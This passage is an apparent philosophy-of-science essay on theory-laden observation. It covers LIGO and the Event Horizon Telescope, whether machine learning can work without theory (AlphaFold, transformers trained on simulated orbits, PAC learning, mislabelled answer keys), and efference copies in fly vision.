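standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. If the correlation between the template and the signal is only 0.3, this drops to 3, and the signal is hard to tell from a chance fluctuation. A search of this kind can therefore miss waves that don't look the way Einstein's theory implies.

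But LIGO also ran two searches that used no templates. They looked for bursts of extra power that appeared in both detectors at nearly the same time. The detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart, so a wave moving at the speed of light takes at most a hundredth of a second to travel from one to the other. These searches found GW150914 too, and Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the detection did not depend on assuming Einstein's theory.

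Searching without a template is less sensitive. In the example above, someone who measured only the total power in the 1,600 readings would find an excess of less than 2 standard deviations instead of 10. Real searches do better by looking at small ranges of time and frequency, but they usually still report detections with less confidence than template searches do. Disturbances in the detector also cause more false detections in these searches, and LIGO uses them to find such disturbances and discard the affected data. The two kinds of search support each other, because detecting the burst without templates shows that physicists did not get the signal out of their own assumptions, and matching it to a template shows that it had the shape of a wave from merging black holes.

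Before 2015, a small team twice secretly added fake signals to LIGO's data to see how their colleagues would handle them. This showed that the analysis could find waves of the expected shape but, like the pulses in Weber's dispute, it could not show that real waves have that shape. Better evidence that LIGO was a good detector came in 2017, when LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy picked up waves from two merging neutron stars, and telescopes saw light from the same event. Collins himself decided within days that the 2015 signal was real. He says that physicists can now use an experiment's outcome to judge whether it was done competently, which they couldn't do for Weber's.

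### Why the masses have no second route

Physicists don't only want to know that a wave arrived. They also want to know what produced it, and here they have no method that does without a theory of gravity. Two black holes circling each other lose energy to gravitational waves, so they move closer together and circle faster, and the frequency of the waves rises. In Einstein's theory, the rate of this rise is at first nearly proportional to

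*M*ᶜ⁵ᐟ³ × *f* ¹¹ᐟ³,

where *f* is the frequency and *M*ᶜ, the chirp mass, is a combination of the two masses. Physicists measure the frequency and how fast it rises, then calculate the chirp mass.

Suppose real black holes lose energy 10 per cent faster than Einstein's theory implies. The frequency would rise 10 per cent faster too. Physicists who trusted the theory would calculate a chirp mass about 6 per cent too large, and the template for this wrong mass would fit the early part of the signal perfectly. Astronomers had the same problem with the masses of the planets.

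Laboratory experiments eventually solved that problem, but nobody can experiment on black holes. Telescopes can't provide a second measurement either, because a merger of two black holes normally emits only gravitational waves. Doboszewski and Elder consider this the most serious case of theory-ladenness they studied. It risks becoming inferential circularity if physicists also cite the merger as evidence for the theory.

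### What a loud signal can test

Physicists can still check whether the signal is consistent with the theory they used to interpret it. They first did this with GW150914, but the most precise results from a single event come from GW250114, which LIGO detected on 14 January 2025. It came from two black holes of about 34 and 32 solar masses, similar to the pair that produced GW150914, but its signal was about three times as strong relative to the noise. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration, 2025) reports a long series of tests.

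In a residuals test, physicists subtract the best-fitting template from the data and check whether the detectors still share a signal. For GW250114, the remainder had a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 6.9, compared with 76 for the whole signal. Power is proportional to the square of this ratio, so less than 1 per cent of the signal's power was left over. Noise alone would leave at least as much about a third of the time. The result rules out a large departure from the template, whatever its cause. But the test would not reveal a mistake that a wrong mass could hide, because the wrong template would still fit the data and leave no remainder.

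Comparing the early and late parts of the signal is a better way to find such a mistake. Physicists predict the final black hole's mass and spin from the low frequencies, which come mostly from before the merger, and then estimate both again from the high frequencies. Both estimates rely on Einstein's theory, but they depend on the masses in different ways and could have disagreed. For GW250114, the two estimates of the final mass differed by 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from −4 to 9 per cent. A 6 per cent error like the one in the example could therefore have gone unnoticed.

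The collaboration also ran a test that would probably detect it. Physicists write the wave's pattern before the merger as a series of terms, each involving a higher power of the black holes' speed. They let one term differ from its value in Einstein's theory and find the value that best fits the data. In the tighter of two analyses, the leading term had to be within about 3 per cent of Einstein's value. If black holes lost energy 10 per cent faster, that term would differ from Einstein's value by about 9 per cent. But the limit assumes that the other terms are exactly as Einstein's theory implies, so a rival theory that changed several at once might go undetected. For this reason, the collaboration also analysed combined changes, and again found no departure from Einstein's theory.

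After a merger, the new black hole briefly rings like a struck bell. In Einstein's theory, its mass and spin determine the frequency of every tone and how quickly it fades, so one tone is enough to calculate the mass and spin, and a second can conflict with the result. The collaboration first fitted two fading tones without fixing their frequencies in advance. The fainter tone was clearly present until about three thousandths of a second after the signal's peak, and both frequencies were close to the theory's predictions. The fainter tone's frequency could still have differed from its predicted value by tens of per cent.

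Physicists can compare the main tone's frequency with its predicted value more precisely if they assume more. When they used only the data after the peak, the tone's frequency could be anywhere from 13 per cent below the predicted value to 43 per cent above it. When they used the whole signal and assumed that Einstein's theory holds until the merger, the range narrowed to between 0 and 4 per cent above. Most of this improvement comes from a more precise prediction, which physicists get by applying the theory to the earlier part of the signal, so someone who doubts the theory there has no reason to accept the narrower range.

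In the combined results from 17 earlier events, the main tone had seemed to last about 16 per cent longer than Einstein's theory predicts, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 34 per cent. The collaboration suggested several explanations, including unusual noise, unrealistic assumptions about which black holes are common, and chance. These are reasonable, but physicists are more likely to look for such explanations when a result disagrees with Einstein than when it agrees. It helps that GW250114, a much clearer signal, gave a difference of −1 per cent, with an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points.

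In *GW250114*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) used the same signal to test Stephen Hawking's theorem that the total surface area of black holes never decreases. They calculated the areas before and after the merger without using the data from around it, so their test relied less on a description of the most violent part of the event.

### The ring in M87

The Event Horizon Telescope relies on theory in a different place. In April 2017 it combined eight radio telescopes at six sites to observe M87*, the object at the centre of the galaxy M87. Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the pattern of brightness on the sky. Eight telescopes make at most 28 pairs. The earth's rotation adds more measurements, but a very large number of different images would still fit the data.

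In *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, Doboszewski and Elder (2024) explain how the collaboration decided which features of the image to trust. No other instrument could resolve as much detail, so the collaboration compared several analyses of the same data. Three imaging methods all produced a ring about 42 microarcseconds across, with a dark centre. Two of the methods gave sharper images than the third, and the collaboration blurred those images to match the third. It also tested the methods on artificial data to check that they wouldn't produce a ring when the source had none. None of these steps required strong assumptions about gravity.

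The collaboration did need such assumptions to get a mass from the ring. It used three methods. One matched features of the image, such as the size of the ring, to simulations of hot gas around a black hole. Another fitted the simulations directly to the telescope data. The third fitted simple shapes, such as crescents, to the data and used the simulations to convert their size into a mass. The methods agreed, but they all used the same library of simulations, which assumed that M87* is a black hole of the kind Einstein's theory describes. If those simulations made rings too large for a given mass, all three methods would underestimate the mass.

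The result was an angle of 3.8 ± 0.4 microarcseconds, the apparent size of the length *GM*/*c*² at the distance of M87. Here *M* is the mass of the black hole, *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. At a distance of 55 million light-years, the angle corresponds to 6.5 ± 0.7 billion solar masses.

Unlike merging black holes, M87* also affects things that ordinary telescopes can see. Astronomers had already estimated its mass at a little over 6 billion solar masses from the motions of nearby stars, and at about 3.5 billion from the motions of gas. The new figure agrees well with the stellar estimate but not with the gas estimate. If the gas estimate were right, Einstein's theory would imply a ring only about 23 microarcseconds across. So the agreement with the stellar estimate is good evidence for the simulations only if astronomers have other reasons to prefer that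 estimate, such as doubts about whether the gas moves in simple circles. If they prefer it because it agrees with the ring, they can't then count the agreement as an independent check.

Strong assumptions can also help scientists learn more from poor data. Between 2009 and 2013, arrays with too few telescopes to make an image observed M87*, and a plain blob fitted each set of data as well as a ring did. When astronomers used the 2017 image as a starting point, the best-fitting rings had a similar size from year to year, whereas the blobs changed size, shape and direction. This suggests that the ring was there all along, though the earlier data alone could not have shown it.

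In 2022 Avery Broderick and colleagues reported a much thinner ring inside the image, made of light that had bent around the black hole before escaping. They had fitted the data with a thin ring, as the theory suggests, plus a flexible image for everything else. Paul Tiede and colleagues then ran the method on simulated data from which they had removed the thin ring, and it still detected one. They took this as a reason to assume little theory when trying to detect something new.

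*Theory-mediated detection of novel phenomena in astrophysics* (Elder, 2024) disagrees. LIGO's templates assume a great deal of theory and work very well, because noise in the detectors is unrelated to the shape of the waves. The thin ring is hard to detect because the rest of the light also forms a ring. Elder argues that a more detailed theory of the thin ring might help astronomers tell the two apart. This seems right, because if a method is almost as likely to report a ring when there isn't one as when there is, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, whether the method assumes too much or too little.

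### Five strategies and what they cost

Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies for reducing the risks of theory-laden observations. The most straightforward is to find independent evidence, as astronomers did with the stars around M87*. Such evidence is not available for the masses of two black holes in a single merger.

Scientists can also weaken their claims by varying their assumptions and widening the error bars to cover the results. Blurring the sharper images of M87* was an example. This would defeat the purpose of LIGO's mass estimates, which physicists want to change when the theory or the signal does. Physicists would learn almost nothing about the black holes from error bars wide enough to suit every theory of gravity.

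Scientists can also compare the data with an explicit alternative. The Event Horizon Telescope team considered wormholes and boson stars, hypothetical objects that lack a black hole's point of no return. The LIGO team considered dynamical Chern-Simons gravity, which adds an effect that becomes important below a certain length. From the main tone of GW250114, they estimated this length to be less than about 32 or 40 kilometres, depending on how the black hole vibrates. Such a comparison is very informative about one rival, but it requires working out what that rival predicts, which is often extremely difficult.

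Scientists can test many rival theories at once by searching for an effect that they share. If a supposed black hole were some other object with a surface, gravitational waves might bounce off it and produce echoes after a merger, whatever the surface was made of. Physicists have looked for these echoes without success. At M87*, astronomers could look for light that a surface emits or reflects. Finding either effect would show that something was wrong with the usual account, but not which alternative was right.

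The last strategy, parameterisation, adds adjustable terms to the accepted theory, as in the test of the terms before the merger. Nicolás Yunes and Frans Pretorius developed a general version for gravitational waves in 2009. It covers theories that nobody has worked out in detail, but only if the waves they predict are close enough to those Einstein's theory predicts for the added terms to describe the difference. Yunes and Pretorius acknowledged that other sets of terms were possible.

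### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Physicists can't explicitly compare Einstein's theory with one that nobody has proposed. The other tests could still reveal that Einstein's theory is wrong before anyone knows what should replace it. A residuals test could detect a strange feature in a wave, and a search without templates could find a strong signal that looked nothing like a black-hole merger. Fainter signals of that kind would be easy to miss, so the catalogue of known events probably favours those that resemble the templates.

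None of these tests helps with a rival that makes the same predictions. This is a real possibility, since some other theories of gravity allow exactly the same rotating black holes as Einstein's. Suppose half of the probability that Einstein is wrong belongs to theories that would give the same frequency for the main tone, and the other half to theories that could put it anywhere within 50 per cent of his value. A measurement that narrows the frequency to a range 4 per cent wide, and agrees with Einstein, has a probability of about 0.04 on the theories in the second group. If we treat its probability as 1 on Einstein's theory and on the first group, the likelihood ratio is

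1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04) ≈ 1.9.

A perfect measurement would only raise this to 2. It would almost eliminate the second group, but it would not help distinguish Einstein's theory from the first group. The division into halves is also a guess, because nobody can list theories that haven't been thought of yet.

Physicists can make it harder for a rival theory to go undetected by testing different kinds of phenomena. A theory that predicts the same main gravitational-wave tone as general relativity may still predict that black holes approach each other differently, or that light comes from a surface. Before 1915, general relativity was itself an alternative that nobody had thought of. More precise observations of Neptune would not have revealed how it differs from Newton's theory, but Mercury was close enough to the sun for the difference to be detectable.

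## Can a machine learn from data without a theory?

Physicists searching for gravitational waves can choose how much of Einstein's theory to build into the search. In his 2008 article *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that scientists would soon be able to leave theory out altogether. He predicted that with enough data they could look for patterns without starting from a hypothesis.

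Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, traces this idea in later writing about machine learning, in which a computer program adjusts itself to fit examples. A 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the usual method as looking for hidden patterns in a large data set "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". Some philosophers have defended similar views. Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović argue that traditional statisticians start from assumptions about causes, whereas machine learning is "theory-agnostic" and so predicts well but explains little. Mieke Boon agrees that no theory goes into the learning process, but concludes that machine learning therefore can't replace science. Wolfgang Pietsch, more moderately, thinks scientists need theory to choose a question and the relevant variables, but don't have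 to assume anything about how those variables are related.

Learning from data can seem to require no theory because the same procedure works on unrelated subjects. To predict blood pressure from age, a program might use the formula *a* × age + *b*. It starts with arbitrary values of *a* and *b*, measures the average squared error on a set of examples, changes both numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats. A neural network learns similarly, but with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nothing in this procedure refers to hearts or arteries, and the same program could predict the price of a house from its floor area.

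### Two switches and a lamp

Suppose two switches control a lamp. A learner sees that the lamp is off when both switches are down and on when exactly one is up. If one raised switch is enough to light the lamp, it will also be on when both are up. If the switches work like those at the top and bottom of a staircase, where flipping either one changes the lamp, it will be off when both are up. Both kinds of wiring imply exactly what the learner has seen, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

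The switches have four combinations, and the lamp could be on or off for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Observing the lamp under any three combinations eliminates 14 of these and leaves two, which disagree about the fourth. The learner's prediction for the fourth will be right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 16 rules, every learner is therefore right exactly half the time, whether it looks for the simplest rule or always predicts "on".

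More data does not change this. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations. After someone has observed 1,000 of them, about 17 million rules still fit all the observations. Averaged over those rules, any learner will get 12 of the other 24 combinations right.

The lamp is a small example of David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that, averaged over all possible targets, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen. A method that does well in practice must therefore favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. This preference is called its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes inductive bias as the set of functions that a method tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data.

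### How much the theorem proves

The theorem gives every possible rule the same weight. For the lamp, this is like assuming that someone tossed a coin for each combination of switches to decide whether the lamp would be on. In that case, the first three combinations would not help anyone predict the fourth. But electricians don't wire lamps at random. If nine out of ten lamps that behave like this one stay on when both switches are up, a learner that predicts "on" will be right 90 per cent of the time. So the theorem doesn't imply that all learners do equally well in the actual world.

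Photographs illustrate how far the world is from the theorem's assumption. If every arrangement of pixels were equally likely, almost every picture would look like the static on an untuned television. Batterman and Woodward (2025) point out in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that in real pictures, brightness usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges. They describe photographs that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The contrast statistics of these pictures looked much the same at different scales.

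Many researchers think the usual way of training neural networks favours smooth functions. Batterman and Woodward find this plausible, but they argue it can't fully explain why networks recognize new images. A preference for smoothness helps only because images are mostly smooth, and networks may fail on data that lack this structure. They were criticizing the classical theory of statistical learning, which allows the data to follow any pattern, but the same point limits the force of the no-free-lunch theorem.

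So a learner needs some assumption that the data can't supply. But the assumption doesn't have to be a scientific theory, and nobody has to state it or even know about it. For example, the assumption that nearby pixels tend to be alike is much weaker than a theory of how the brain works, and it can help a network classify brain scans.

### AlphaFold and the misleading plots

Andrews argues that no use of machine learning in science is free of theory. Machine learning generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones, which always requires background assumptions, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. Andrews adds that trying to avoid theory leads to bad science and supports this with two cases.

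The successful case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but the shape is much harder to work out. One clue comes from evolution. If a change at one place in the chain tends to accompany a change at a distant place, the two places probably touch when the chain folds.

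DeepMind built this clue into the system. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms and receives the known shapes of a few similar proteins. It builds a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids, then refines the table and the sequence comparison through 48 stages, using each to update the other. It then calculates the positions of the atoms and passes the result back through the stages several times. The developers also designed a measure of error for this problem, which penalized the system for orienting parts of the chain wrongly and, late in training, for breaking the known geometry of chemical bonds. In an international test, its predictions came close to the shapes that biologists had found by experiment.

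The unsuccessful case is the use of two-dimensional plots to look for groups of similar cells. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells. Many use one program to reduce these measurements to a few dozen numbers per cell, then another to reduce those to two, and plot each cell as a dot. Supporters of the method say that the structure in the plot comes from the data themselves.

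This can't be done without distortion. Four types of cell could all be equally different from one another, like the corners of a pyramid with four equilateral faces, but no more than three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. The best flat arrangement of four points is a square, which makes two of the six pairs look 41 per cent more different than the others. With hundreds of types, the program has to distort many more distances, and its settings affect which ones.

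In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the method on a shape they already knew. They could not recognize it in the resulting plot, which contained groups that did not exist in the original. They recommended that biologists decide in advance which features interest them and choose a method that preserves those features.

These cases show that theory can help and that supposedly neutral methods can mislead, but they don't show that theory determined which methods succeeded. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with known shapes, whereas biologists looking at a plot of cells usually don't know what groups to expect. Chari and Pachter found the problem without a theory of cells. Like James Levine, who found a strong signal in random numbers, they showed that a method was unreliable by using it where they knew the answer.

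### What counts as theory?

In *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026) defend a position between Anderson's and Andrews's. They think scientists need the theory of their field to use a machine-learning model, but mostly don't need it to build one.

They contrast machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population of *N* people into *S* who can catch a disease, *I* who are infected and *R* who have recovered or died. Each day, *βSI*/*N* people become infected and *γI* recover or die. In a town of 100,000 with 90,000 people at risk and 1,000 infected, if *β* is 0.3 and *γ* is 0.1, 270 people will become infected and 100 will recover or die in a day. Epidemiologists estimate *β* and *γ* from data, but the equations come from theory. For example, nobody in the model catches the disease twice, because epidemiologists have assumed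 that recovery brings immunity.

Termine and colleagues then imagine a neural network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An engineer could retrain it on knee scans of a similar format to detect arthritis, perhaps changing a few settings, without learning anything about knees. By contrast, economists who use the epidemic model to study how financial risk spreads have to argue that the risk spreads like a disease.

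In a 2024 draft, Termine and colleagues distinguished three ways theory can relate to machine learning. In their terms, a step in building a model is theory-indifferent if people can carry it out without referring to the theory of the field. Theory-aid is the use of that theory by scientists to interpret a finished model and decide what to do with it. A model is theory-infected if theory has entered it by some route other than its construction, usually through the data. For example, biologists organize their databases using biological categories, and a network trained on such a database inherits those categories even if the engineer has never heard of them. They later dropped the term theory-aid, though they still hold that using a model requires theory.

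Termine and colleagues agree with Andrews that AlphaFold has a lot of biological knowledge built into it, but they regard it as an exception, since engineers can build many accurate models without such knowledge. They also point to a trend in psychiatric research. Scientists used to give programs features of brain scans that they had reason to think mattered, such as the thickness of the cortex. Newer networks learn their own features from the pixels, and a neurologist may be unable to interpret them.

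Much of this disagreement is about the word "theory". Termine and colleagues use it only for the knowledge of a particular scientific field, including its vocabulary and background assumptions. Andrews also includes any prior conception of what is being studied, and counts the choice of a class of models as a theoretical assumption. The network for brains and knees passes the same small grid of numbers over every part of an image. In choosing this design, the engineer assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. If someone rearranged the pixels of every scan in the same way, no information would be lost, but the network would do much worse. These assumptions are about images rather than brains, so they count as theory under Andrews's definition but not under that of Termine and colleagues.

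A more substantial disagreement is about where building a model begins. Termine and colleagues exclude the collection and labelling of data, partly because other people usually do this work. This seems a weak reason, because a model depends on how its data were collected and labelled, whoever does the work. If most of the knee scans with arthritis came from one hospital, the network might learn to recognize that hospital's scanner. It would still score well on test images from the same collection. Someone would have to know where the scans came from, or what arthritis looks like, to notice the problem. When Termine and colleagues say that engineers can build accurate models without theory, they mean accurate on data like those used in training.

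Machine learning also raises a question about Bogen and Woodward's claim that theories typically explain phenomena and do not predict data. *The interplay of data models and theories in machine learning* argues that scientists who use these methods routinely infer data from theoretical models. A network trained on enough similar readings can predict individual ones, including the effects of the instrument's quirks, without having found the stable fact that a theory would explain.

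### A network trained on planets

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts data well has also found the law behind the data. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions as sequences. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

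They then gave the network a new task. Someone who has understood Newton's theory should be able to work out the gravitational force on a planet after seeing only a few examples. The researchers trained the network a little further on the forces at 1 per cent of the points in orbits from our own solar system, and asked it for the rest. Its answers were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. Newton's formula is

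*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all, whereas according to Newton's law, doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

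The strange formulas may not describe how the network produces its answers. If those answers are poor, a program that looks for a short formula to fit them will produce a strange one, whether or not the network uses anything like it. The comparison was also not quite fair. The comparison model received the masses directly, but the network would have had to infer them from positions rounded to the nearest two million kilometres or so, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Doubling Jupiter's mass would shorten its twelve-year orbit by only about two days.

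The training data also did little to favor Newton's theory over Kepler's laws. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, which is very small, so every simulated orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough to predict every position. As Smith shows, astronomers learned a great deal from the small departures from ellipses that Newton's theory led them to expect.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had mistakes, but the legal moves on them were frequently the same as on the real board. This suggests that the networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training required.

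### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces if researchers change three things about how it learns. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them like words, with no initial information about which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space, which would have made distances hard to calculate. They gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This caused small errors to build up until planets flew off or fell into the sun, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors.

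The network now predicted orbits well, but its method was still closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. When the researchers gave it 100 earlier positions, they could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. After they limited it to the two most recent positions, they could read the force more accurately than the shape.

Newton's theory explains why two positions are enough. If a planet is at **r**₀ and then at **r**₁, and the time between observations, Δ*t*, is short, its next position is approximately

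2**r**₁ − **r**₀ + **a**Δ*t*²,

where **a** is its acceleration towards the sun. The first two terms say where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. In the units that Liu and colleagues used, gravity then shifts it towards the sun by about 0.04 if it is at a distance of 1, and by 0.01 if it is at a distance of 2. A network that sees only two positions has to work out this shift, which is proportional to the force. With many positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along the curve.

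Liu and colleagues describe the limit of two positions as a simple, general assumption that the near future depends only on the immediate past. But they chose it because they knew that Newton's equations have this form. They acknowledge that they also had to know about forces to look for them inside the network. They did not repeat the original test of whether the network would use Newton's law in a new task, and a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

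The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately than the one given two. This fits Termine and colleagues' view that engineers don't need the theory of a field to build a good predictor. But the researchers needed a hint from physics to get a network to represent forces, which fits Andrews's view. We can't learn much from either experiment about large models trained on text, since their training data describes Newton's law many times.

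### Is learning theory circular?

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical framework for machine learning that deals with unseen cases. It is now known as PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". It assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same source and none affects the others. It also assumes that future cases come from that source.

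Suppose someone sets the lamp's switches at random, with fixed probabilities, and a learner watches 60 times. A rule that is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time has less than a 0.18 per cent chance (0.9⁶⁰) of fitting all 60 observations. There are only 16 rules, so the chance that at least one such rule fits is less than 3 per cent. The learner can pick any rule that fits and be at least 97 per cent confident that it will be right at least 90 per cent of the time.

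This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, which covers only errors on combinations the learner hasn't seen. In PAC learning, most future cases may repeat combinations the learner has already seen. If both switches are up in only one case in a thousand, the learner may never see that combination and may guess wrong about it, but the mistake will rarely matter.

Kim and Kang argue in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (November 2026) that this kind of reasoning is circular when a machine is trying to learn a true probability. The learner in the lamp example can see when its prediction is wrong. But if a machine predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain and it rains, the true probability might have been 70 per cent or 40 per cent. To count how often the machine's probabilities are wrong, someone would already have to know the true ones. The i.i.d. assumption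 avoids this problem by supposing that the probability is the same every time, but Kim and Kang object that this is itself a claim about what the machine is trying to learn.

They are right that the i.i.d. assumption is a claim about the target, but it doesn't specify the probability. If a coin lands heads 70 times in 100, that result is about 500 trillion times as likely if the chance of heads is 70 per cent as if it is 30 per cent. Both hypotheses satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, and the data strongly favour the first. Robert Millikan likewise assumed that charge comes in whole units and then used his measurements to find the size of the unit. It would be circular to cite the estimate of 70 per cent as evidence that the tosses were i.i.d., but PAC learning doesn't require this.

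Data can also count against the i.i.d. assumption. If the 70 heads all came first and the 30 tails afterwards, we would conclude that something had changed, because under the assumption the chance of that order, given the number of heads, is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁵. But no record can show that the next toss will be like the earlier ones. Kim and Kang are right about this too, but it is Hume's problem, which affects everyone who makes predictions. They propose that a machine has learned a probability only if it can prove from its records, without any such assumption, that its estimates will converge on the truth. Their example of success is the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealized collection of text. This avoids the problem because a finite collection can be recorded completely, so there is nothing left to predict.

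In practice, the more urgent question is whether the i.i.d. assumption is close enough to the truth. The assumption was safe for the orbit network because its test systems came from the same simulation as its training systems. It may fail when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a machine's own outputs have changed the data.

### When the answer key is wrong

In much of machine learning, people label each example with the answer they consider correct. These labels depend on theory like any other data. AlphaFold's developers used protein shapes that biologists had worked out from experiments, partly by using the physics of how X-rays scatter. If a label is wrong, a program that gives the right answer will be marked wrong, and training will adjust it to repeat the label's mistake.

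As models improve, their disagreements with the answer key become better evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose a key is wrong on 6 per cent of questions and a model on 2 per cent, and that their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 8 per cent of the questions, and the model will be right in about three quarters of those cases. A model that was wrong on 30 per cent of the questions would be right in only about one disagreement in eight.

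When a model and the answer key disagree about a calculation, people can settle the disagreement by going through the calculation line by line. A doctor's opinion of a scan is harder to check, because that may require another test or years of following the patient. If people recheck only the answers that disagree with the key, they will miss any mistakes that the model and the key share. Shared mistakes are especially likely if the model learned from labels made by the same experts who made the key.

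## How do a perceiver's own actions determine what it observes?

The neural network that learned to predict orbits observed only solar systems that researchers had chosen in advance, but people and animals partly choose what they observe. When someone turns their head or walks around a building, they change what reaches their senses, so what they observe depends on what they do as well as on what they believe.

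Even very simple animals need to distinguish sensory changes caused by their own movements from those caused by changes in the world. When you look from one side of a room to the other, the image of the room sweeps across your retinas, much as it would if the room had moved. An animal that could not tell the difference would constantly react to its own movements.

### The reafference principle

*Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) distinguishes reafference, the sensory input an animal causes by moving, from exafference, the input caused by changes in the world. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt started with a movement and asked what the nervous system does with the sensations that follow, whereas physiologists usually started with a stimulus and asked what response it produced.

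Their best-known experiment used a drone fly inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it. This reflex, called the optomotor response, helps a fly stay on course. If a gust of wind swings the fly to the left, its surroundings seem to move right, and turning right corrects the error. But when the cylinder was still, the fly could turn freely. Turning left made the stripes move right across its eyes, so the reflex should have turned it back to the right, but didn't.

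To test whether the fly ignored what it saw while turning, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted its head through 180 degrees, which reversed the direction in which the stripes moved across its eyes. If the fly had ignored the stripes, it should still have turned normally. Instead, once it started turning in either direction, it kept circling.

They proposed that when the fly sends a command to its muscles, a copy of the command, called the efference copy, cancels the sensation that the movement should produce. The fly then responds only to what remains. If it turns 30 degrees to the left, the image moves 30 degrees to the right, as expected, so nothing remains. If the fly's head is twisted, the same turn moves the image 30 degrees to the left instead. Subtracting the expected movement leaves 60 degrees to the left, which the fly follows by turning further left.

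Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion the same year in the United States. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) reports that he rotated one eye of a fish and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the brain that received signals from the rotated eye. He called the internal signal a corollary discharge. Biologists now use the term for any signal from a motor command that affects how an animal processes sensations.

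Closing one eye and gently pressing on the lid of the other makes the world seem to move. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz explained that the finger moves the eye without any command to the eye muscles. In modern terms, nothing cancels the movement of the image. The physician Kornmüller produced the opposite situation by paralysing people's eye muscles with curare. When they tried to look right, they saw the whole scene flip to the right. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, explains that the image did not shift as expected, which is what would happen if the surroundings had moved with the gaze.

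Bridgeman and Delgado (1984), in *Sensory effects of eyepress are due to efference*, point out that Helmholtz's explanation is sometimes backwards. If someone keeps looking at a target, their eye muscles can resist the finger, so the command to the muscles changes while the image stays almost still. The apparent movement alone can't show which explanation is right, because an unexpected two-degree shift and an expected two-degree shift that doesn't happen both leave a two-degree difference between the expected and actual image positions.

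### Did the fly need a copy of its command?

The original fly experiment did not require an efference copy. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, note that Mittelstaedt himself realized this in 1951. The fly might just add its own urge to turn to the reflex. Let *c* be the speed at which it would turn without the reflex, *ω* the speed at which it actually turns, and *k* the strength of the reflex. The image moves at the same speed as the fly in the opposite direction, so

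*ω* = *c* − *kω*, which gives *ω* = *c*/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 2, the reflex slows the turn to a third of its speed but doesn't stop it. Twisting the head changes the minus sign to a plus. If *k* is greater than 1, any increase in speed then causes a larger one, and the fly circles as fast as it can. So this explanation also predicts both of the original results.

Heisenberg and Wolf tested for an efference copy by gluing fruit flies to a device that measured how hard they tried to turn. The flies made these attempts in bursts of about half a second. If the surroundings moved during a burst in the direction that a real turn would have produced, the flies did not respond. If the surroundings moved the other way, the flies responded quickly and strongly. If the reflex were simply added to the urge to turn, the flies should have responded in both cases. Later recordings from the fly's brain support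 the efference copy. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016) report in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system* that, during rapid turns, signals related to movement silence a neuron involved in the optomotor response.

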